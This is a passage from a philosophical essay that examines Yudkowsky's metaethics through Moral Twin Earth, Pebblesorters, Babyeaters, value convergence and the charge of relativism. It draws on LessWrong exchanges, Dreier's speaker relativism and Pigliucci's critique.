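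Sayre-McCord suggests instead that moral words pick out moral kinds, whose boundaries are determined by moral theory rather than science. Two communities mean the same by "right" if their uses of it respond to the same moral kind, even if a scientist would see nothing in common between the acts they praise. This could let us disagree with the people of Moral Twin Earth while still denying that the Pebblesorters are talking about morality, since a sensible moral theory is unlikely to count prime heaps as a moral kind. But it also means nobody can tell who disagrees with whom without first doing some moral philosophy.

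The remaining option is to accept that the two communities do not disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (Rubin, 2014) discusses this as a position that some realists take, and Yudkowsky takes the same position on aliens. Its defenders can add that the communities are still in conflict, because they want to do incompatible things.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a difficulty for anyone who stops there. Suppose a visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows everything about what is right and everything about what is right in the local sense. She still has to decide which to consult when she acts. Yudkowsky's 2012 essay suggests a reply. If she asks which she should consult, "should" is a word of her own language, so the answer is that she should do what is right. If she asks which is *really* better, "really better" must also have some standard behind it, and he expects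 that standard to favour life and happiness. A local philosopher could give the same reply in the local language, as could a Pebblesorter, so the reply leaves the visitor and the philosopher without a question they could both ask.

### Babyeaters, Spaniards and abolitionists

The Babyeaters, aliens from Yudkowsky's fiction who eat their young, are a harder case than the Pebblesorters because their word looks much more like a moral one. In the 2010 LessWrong discussion *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky denied that humans and Babyeaters hold different views of one subject. He said the translation software was wrong to render both the human word and the Babyeater word as "morality". With that corrected, the Babyeaters would agree with us about what is moral, and we would agree with them about what is "babyeating". Both species would also agree that humans and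 Babyeaters find different sorts of facts compelling.

A critic in the same discussion asked why this was a mistranslation rather than a disagreement. The critic wrote that one could argue the same way about Spaniards. If morality is about protecting freedoms, then Spaniards who restrict freedoms and call it "ética" must be talking about something else, perhaps honouring family duty. That is absurd, because "ética" means ethics. Even within one language, a defender of slavery could say that morality is about the proper relationship between the races, and that abolitionists are not disagreeing with him but discussing a separate subject called abolitionism.

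Yudkowsky's best answer is that humans share something deeper than their opinions. The slaveholder also feels pity and responds to arguments about how he would like to be treated, so he may be wrong about the question that his own word "right" stands for. One reader defended Yudkowsky in this way, suggesting that people have much the same evolved structures behind their moral judgements even when they differ about particular issues. Another proposed a practical test, that two reasonable people disagree when they have a good chance of settling the matter by argument, and they have no such chance if they are moved by entirely different things.

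By that test we can disagree with Spaniards, and probably with slaveholders, since arguments helped turn many people against slavery. So Yudkowsky need not treat foreigners as aliens. But this does not answer the critic's point about translation. Someone compiling a Spanish dictionary sees that Spaniards use "ética" when discussing how people ought to live and writes down "ethics", without first working out which arguments would persuade Spaniards in the long run. A dictionary of the Babyeaters' language made in the same way might well translate one of their words as "morality".

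Yudkowsky allows that humans can talk past one another. In the 2012 essay, he lists three possible causes of a quarrel over what is fair. People may reason badly from a standard they share, or they may have their facts wrong, as when someone thinks there are two pies. Or they may have attached different standards to the word "fair", in which case they want different things but are not disagreeing about anything.

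### Do human values converge?

How often the last of these happens depends on whether people would still differ after hearing all the arguments. Several readers raised this question in August 2008. One suspected that the first moral arguments a person hears affect how she responds to later ones, and that she therefore has no single ideal morality to approach.

A commenter called Jadagul made the point more precise. Suppose learning one set of facts would lead me, properly by my present standards, to adopt morality A, while learning a second set would lead me to morality B. If there is only one morality I can end up with, then learning both sets must lead me to it, whichever I learn first. Jadagul accepted that this might sometimes happen but saw no reason why it always should. Another reader replied that if the order mattered, that would be an error to correct, like the effects of a pill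 swallowed by mistake. But correcting it requires a standard, and by then each morality may be an error by the standards of the other.

Yudkowsky replied to his critics, "I never said that extrapolating human morality gives you a single outcome." He was referring to his proposal for an AI guided by "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He explained that "coherent" meant the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that fit together, and was not a prediction that they would. Where a person's values could develop in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not make the choice itself. He added that there would be an ethical dilemma if large parts of humanity were already heading for different outcomes.

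This is a sensible instruction for an AI, but it complicates the account of meaning. If a woman's values could develop in two ways, both faithful to where she started, then "what she would value after full reflection" could refer to two different sets of values. Her word "right" still has a clear reference wherever the two sets agree, as they presumably do about murder. Where they differ, Chappell's second claim doesn't determine what her word refers to. She and a friend could start with the same question, develop their values differently, and end up meaning different things by "right" without either having made a mistake.

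After Yudkowsky's clarification, one reader came to mostly agree with him. The reader suspected each of us would arrive at different moral views, but with enough in common for moral arguments to work, since almost everyone thinks random slaughter of three-year-olds is bad. The reader admitted having no real evidence for this and could not immediately think of a way to get any.

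## Is this relativism under another name?

Many readers thought Yudkowsky would be a relativist even if every human would end up with the same values, because morality would still be relative to a species instead of a person or a culture. He had denied being a relativist, "not even in the slightest", in the 14 August 2008 post that gave the Pebblesorters their "p" words. Readers were still arguing with him about it years later, partly because "relativism" names several claims, some of which he accepts.

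### What counts as relativism?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), whose latest revision dates from June 2026, defines metaethical relativism as the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. (People also use the word for the observation that societies disagree deeply about morals, and for the advice that they should tolerate one another. Neither is at issue here.)

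In the crudest version of relativism, an act is right if the relevant people approve of it, so a society that came to approve of murder would make murder right. Yudkowsky rejects this view completely, and he uses most of his examples, including the pill and the AI that does what its programmer wants, to argue against it.

He also rejects what the encyclopedia calls agent relativism, which judges people by their own standards. An agent relativist would say that the Babyeaters act rightly when they eat their young. Yudkowsky judges them by the standard that his own word "right" stands for. An appraiser relativist would also judge them by his own standards, because he holds that the relevant standards are those of the person making the judgement. Unlike Yudkowsky, though, he thinks a Babyeater who calls the practice right may also be speaking truly about rightness.

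A subtler theory concerns what moral words mean. In *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), the philosopher James Dreier starts from internalism, the thesis that nobody can sincerely accept a moral judgement without having a reason that motivates them. He argues that a form of relativism explains this best. On his theory, "right" works rather like "I", which has one rule of use but refers to a different person for each speaker. What "right" refers to depends on the speaker's moral outlook.

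Dreier says that outlook settles what a moral word applies to in every possible world, including worlds where people have other outlooks. If a woman who abhors eating babies describes an imaginary world where everyone approves of it, her word "wrong" keeps the content her actual outlook gives it, so she can truly say that eating babies is wrong there too.

Some philosophers call this contextualism and keep "relativism" for theories on which a moral sentence means the same for everyone but varies in truth. The view is very close to Chappell's reconstruction, in which the speaker's idealised values fix what "right" refers to. Yudkowsky accepts that humans and Pebblesorters use their words for different things, but he does not think this makes rightness relative.

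He also accepts that no argument would persuade every possible mind. That alone does not make him a relativist, though some readers thought it did. No argument would persuade the Anti-Inductors to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, even though whether it will rise does not depend on anyone's point of view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts relativism with moral objectivism, the view that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false in an absolute sense, that some are true, and that evidence available to any reasonable and well-informed person can sometimes justify accepting them. Yudkowsky's view seems to meet this definition, though his critics complain that it does so too easily. A Pebblesorter who learned exactly what humans mean by "wrong" could work out that torture is wrong and still go on sorting pebbles.

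### The umpire and the spaceship

Yvain2, one of the readers who had proposed "h-right", called the theory brilliant and shared the moral beliefs behind it, but could not see where it stopped being relativist (LessWrong, *All of Yvain2's Comments + Replies*). Yvain2 accepted that induction might have to be part of its own justification, but argued that a full justification also needs a reason for choosing one standard over all the other possible ones, and that our only reason for choosing the human standard is that we are human.

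Yvain2 compared two baseball umpires. One settles every hard call in favour of the Yankees. The other always follows his rulebook, which requires him to favour the Yankees. The second umpire can truthfully say that he is applying a rule, but he is no fairer than the first.

The comparison works because the rulebook is fixed in the same way as Yudkowsky's question. If the second umpire fell in love with the Red Sox, his rulebook would still require him to favour the Yankees. So a standard can be independent of what its user now wants and still be partisan. But we call the umpire unfair because he ought to be applying another standard, fairness between teams. Yudkowsky would ask what the corresponding standard is between humans and Pebblesorters. Fairness is already part of human morality, and it is hard to see why either species should obey a standard that neither cares about. Yvain2 could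 accept all of this and reply that "relative" means there is no neutral standard.

In another comment, Yvain2 borrowed an example from Einstein. After a spaceship leaves Earth, five years may pass there while only one passes on board, and each figure is correct relative to its own frame of reference. If we define "time" as time on Earth, a passenger who says that one year has passed is mistaken, or is really talking about "s-years". Time is then no longer relative, even though the physics hasn't changed. Yvain2 concluded that nobody could be a relativist about anything by Yudkowsky's standards.

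When a reader complained that his vocabulary made relativism impossible, Yudkowsky answered that relativism was indeed incoherent. He wrote that if anything anyone wanted were right, that would itself be an ethical theory, and not a relative one. He also found it strange that someone who treated "right" as a variable would accuse him of relativism for treating it as a constant.

This answers a person who thinks that wanting something makes it right, since that is one rule for everybody, but it doesn't answer Yvain2. Einstein said that the question "how long did it take?" is incomplete until someone specifies a frame, not that every measurement of time is correct. A speaker relativist says something similar about "is it right?".

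The better reply is that the two cases are not much alike. Clocks on Earth and on the ship measure the same kind of thing, and physicists can convert one reading into the other. No formula converts a verdict on torture into a verdict on a heap of 91 pebbles, so there is little reason to say that humans and Pebblesorters measure one quantity in two frames. The analogy fits the people of Moral Twin Earth much better, because they use "right" for the same purposes as we do.

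### Can the Pebblesorters say the same?

Several readers noticed that Yudkowsky's argument works equally well if the human and Pebblesorter terms are swapped. In one comment, he wrote that humans happen to be the sort of beings who do good, but that this is "a mere happenstance of a moral miracle" and not the justification for having fun instead of sorting pebbles. One reader swapped the terms and replied that Pebblesorters happen to be the sort of beings who do p-good, but that this is a mere happenstance of a p-moral miracle and not the p-justification for sorting pebbles.

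The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines relativism as the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to some standpoint, and that no standpoint is uniquely privileged over the others. The exchange of terms seems to establish the second part, because whatever Yudkowsky says in favour of the human standpoint, a Pebblesorter can say in p-language about its own.

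Yudkowsky is not a moral relativist just because a Pebblesorter might care about primes instead of morality. One reader observed that, by the same reasoning, he would have to be a relativist about primes, because a human might care about morality instead. Yudkowsky thanked the reader for understanding him. The reader's reply is correct, since 91 is not prime from any standpoint, however few creatures care. But humans and Pebblesorters are still in symmetrical positions, because Yudkowsky uses "better" in its human sense when he judges the human standpoint to be better.

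Jadagul, the commenter who had doubted that a person's values must converge, thought most people use "moral" for something that would bind any reasoner. If so, Yudkowsky is using "morality" to mean something else, and should have said that morality does not exist. Yudkowsky addressed a similar complaint in 2010, in the discussion *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. The ordinary view, he wrote, is that it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water-gourd. People start to talk about something transcendent that compels every agent, he said, only after a good deal of bad philosophy. He added that if such a thing existed and could change, it could make murder right even though murder itself had not changed, which ordinary people would never accept.

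Both sides were guessing about ordinary usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports recent evidence that people's intuitions about moral relativism vary widely, so the word "moral" probably doesn't commit most speakers to either picture. Yudkowsky's example also shows less than he wanted, because someone can be sure that the theft was wrong without having any view about whether an alien would have reason to care.

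### What causes us to save a child, and what justifies it

The fullest exchange took place in the same 2010 discussion. One critic agreed with Yudkowsky that no transcendent stuff exists, but said the public already called their shared view moral relativism. Because the theory refers to particular agents, namely humans, it has to explain why we should do what we prefer and not what the Babyeaters prefer. The critic thought the correct answer was "because that's what we prefer", but that people would dislike it because it seems to let human cultures with different values trample on one another.

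Yudkowsky agreed that this answer was relativism, and rejected it. He wrote that the correct answer was "Because children shouldn't die, they should live and be happy and have fun," which does not mention humans. He called it a logical fact that humans find compelling, rather than one about humans. He finds it compelling, which is a physical fact about him, but he does not count that fact as a reason.

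Yudkowsky's answer to "why shouldn't we eat babies?" is much better than the critic's. A man who pulled a child out of a river because humans prefer children to live would have a very strange motive. But the critic had asked how to choose between two standards, and Yudkowsky answered by applying one of them.

The critic then granted the whole point of "No License To Be Human", that changing humans would not change what is right and that Babyeaters who consulted their own brains would get the wrong answer. But "right" refers to one very specific computation out of an enormous number, and the critic asked why Yudkowsky had singled out that one. The critic answered that Yudkowsky had looked at human brains and liked what he found. Nothing Yudkowsky could say would make a Babyeater care about rightness, and the critic thought this lack of a neutral way to persuade everyone made morality relative.

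Another participant added that it could hardly be a coincidence that Yudkowsky referred to the computation that humans, and nothing else in the known universe, carry out. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a causal connection, but said that a cause is not a justification. In his view, we save a baby both because of the logical fact that saving it is right and because of the physical fact that such logical facts move us, but only the logical fact makes saving it right. If the physical fact about humans helped to make it right, he wrote, he would be a relativist, and would have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them.

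This distinction is sound, and Yudkowsky had already drawn it with the calculators. It refutes the inference from "evolution made us care about children" to "children matter because evolution made us care". But the critic had not made that inference. The critic replied that Yudkowsky's "metamorality" depended on humans even though his morality did not, because people doing metaethics are still deciding what will count as a moral justification and cannot yet appeal to one.

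Yudkowsky said this confused him, because he could not see how anyone could decide what ought to count as a justification without already having a moral frame of reference. He wrote that people study their own moral conclusions to discover the premises behind them, but do not build the idea of justification from nothing. The critic answered with the example of an AI whose program for morality need never mention humans, although the programmers would have to examine their own brains to know what to write.

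Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2008 about building a better machine to answer the first calculator's question, so he and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. He was right that nobody can choose a morality from outside every standard, and the critic was right that human brains explain which standard Yudkowsky calls "right". They still disagreed about whether that kind of dependence should be called "relativism".

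### Does the baby-eating test work?

Yudkowsky tests for relativism by asking whether a person would say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to do it. Someone who thinks approval makes things right has to say yes. A speaker relativist like Dreier doesn't have to, because on his view the speaker's actual outlook determines what she calls "right", even when she is talking about worlds where people want something else. So Yudkowsky can answer no and still be a relativist of Dreier's kind.

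A participant in the 2010 discussion said that relativists and Yudkowsky use the word "morality" differently. Relativists use it for any logic that compels an agent on reflection, while Yudkowsky reserves it for the one that actually compels humans. The participant saw one advantage in the relativists' usage because it does not assume that all humans have the same morality.

Yudkowsky and Dreier still disagree about internalism. On Yudkowsky's view, a Babyeater can accept that an act is wrong without having any motive to avoid it. Dreier's case for relativism begins by denying this. He could say that such a Babyeater is only reporting how humans use "wrong", as an atheist can tell you which foods a religion forbids.

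Another reader questioned Yudkowsky's claim that the causal history that made humans care about morality was not luck. The reader argued that if baby-eating would have been wrong even for humans who had evolved to do it, then we were stupendously lucky to evolve to care about what is right. Someone else explained that those other humans would have used "right" for baby-eating and would have congratulated themselves in the same way.

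That does remove the mystery, since any species that names its deepest concerns "right" will care about what it calls right. But the explanation depends on a general rule connecting each species' word with that species' values, the part of the theory that looks most like speaker relativism. Yudkowsky prefers to use "right" in its human sense. In the August 2008 post, he said that humans may well be the only creatures for a very long way who are built to do what is right, and that this might be a moral miracle but is not a causal one.

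In 2010 a reader raised a further challenge, asking whether morality is a subject we discover. The reader said that when he works out the shortest route to his office, he does a computation in his head, but it is about streets outside his head. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who learns that the whole city is imaginary and replies that there is still a fact about what the computation outputs. Mathematics seemed to him more like the real city. A mathematician who wants to know whether P equals NP, a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly, isn't just asking what her chosen axioms imply, he argued. If those axioms didn't settle the question, she would look for others.

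Yudkowsky answered that mathematicians use axioms to specify what they are talking about. If they chose different axioms, they would be discussing something other than the whole numbers, not reaching a different truth about them. He thought morality also needs premises to identify it, and that moral facts are "stored" wherever 2 + 2 = 4 is stored.

This is a fair defence of the claim that moral statements can be true, but a weaker defence of realism, the label the reader was disputing. Yudkowsky had already said he preferred to call himself a cognitivist. The reader's doubt was about what guides the choice of premises. Mathematicians had a notion of number before anyone wrote down axioms for it, and pebbles and sheep seem to have helped them form it. For morality, Yudkowsky can point only to what human minds already care about.

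### Is it logic all the way down?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) raised this issue in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, a response to Yudkowsky's 2012 essay about three people who find a pie. He agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie, and that moral reasoning is a kind of applied logic, but objected to the essay's conclusion that moral judgement is logic "all the way down". He argued that logic needs axioms, and that Yudkowsky had assumed without saying so that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, which neither logic nor physics can justify. Pigliucci thought the justification comes from biology, because morality makes sense only for beings with certain goals and needs, as Aristotle thought.

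A commenter called Ian suspected that Yudkowsky and Pigliucci disagreed less than Pigliucci believed. Ian thought Yudkowsky would probably say that biology explains why humans care about the logical object called morality and not the one called paperclip maximisation. Pigliucci replied that Yudkowsky could not say this coherently, and that if he did, he would have to admit that biology is the right level at which to study moral assumptions.

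Ian's reading is coherent and close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010. Evolution may explain why people count, but nobody has to study evolution to find out whether 91 is prime. Similarly, biology can explain why our moral reasoning starts where it does without being one of its premises. Pigliucci is still right that logic alone doesn't favour Yudkowsky's premises over a paperclip maximiser's. Yudkowsky never thought it did, though "all the way down" can easily give that impression.

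Pigliucci's position has a difficulty that Yudkowsky's avoids. Pigliucci agreed with Yudkowsky that no change to the physical universe would make it right to slaughter babies. But human nature is part of the physical universe, and changes to brains or genes could alter it. If the axioms of morality come from human nature, a sufficiently altered human nature would give different axioms, and these might imply that slaughtering babies is right. Pigliucci could answer that he means human nature as it is now, not as it might become. He would then, like Yudkowsky, be using our present nature to pick out a standard that stays fixed when people change.
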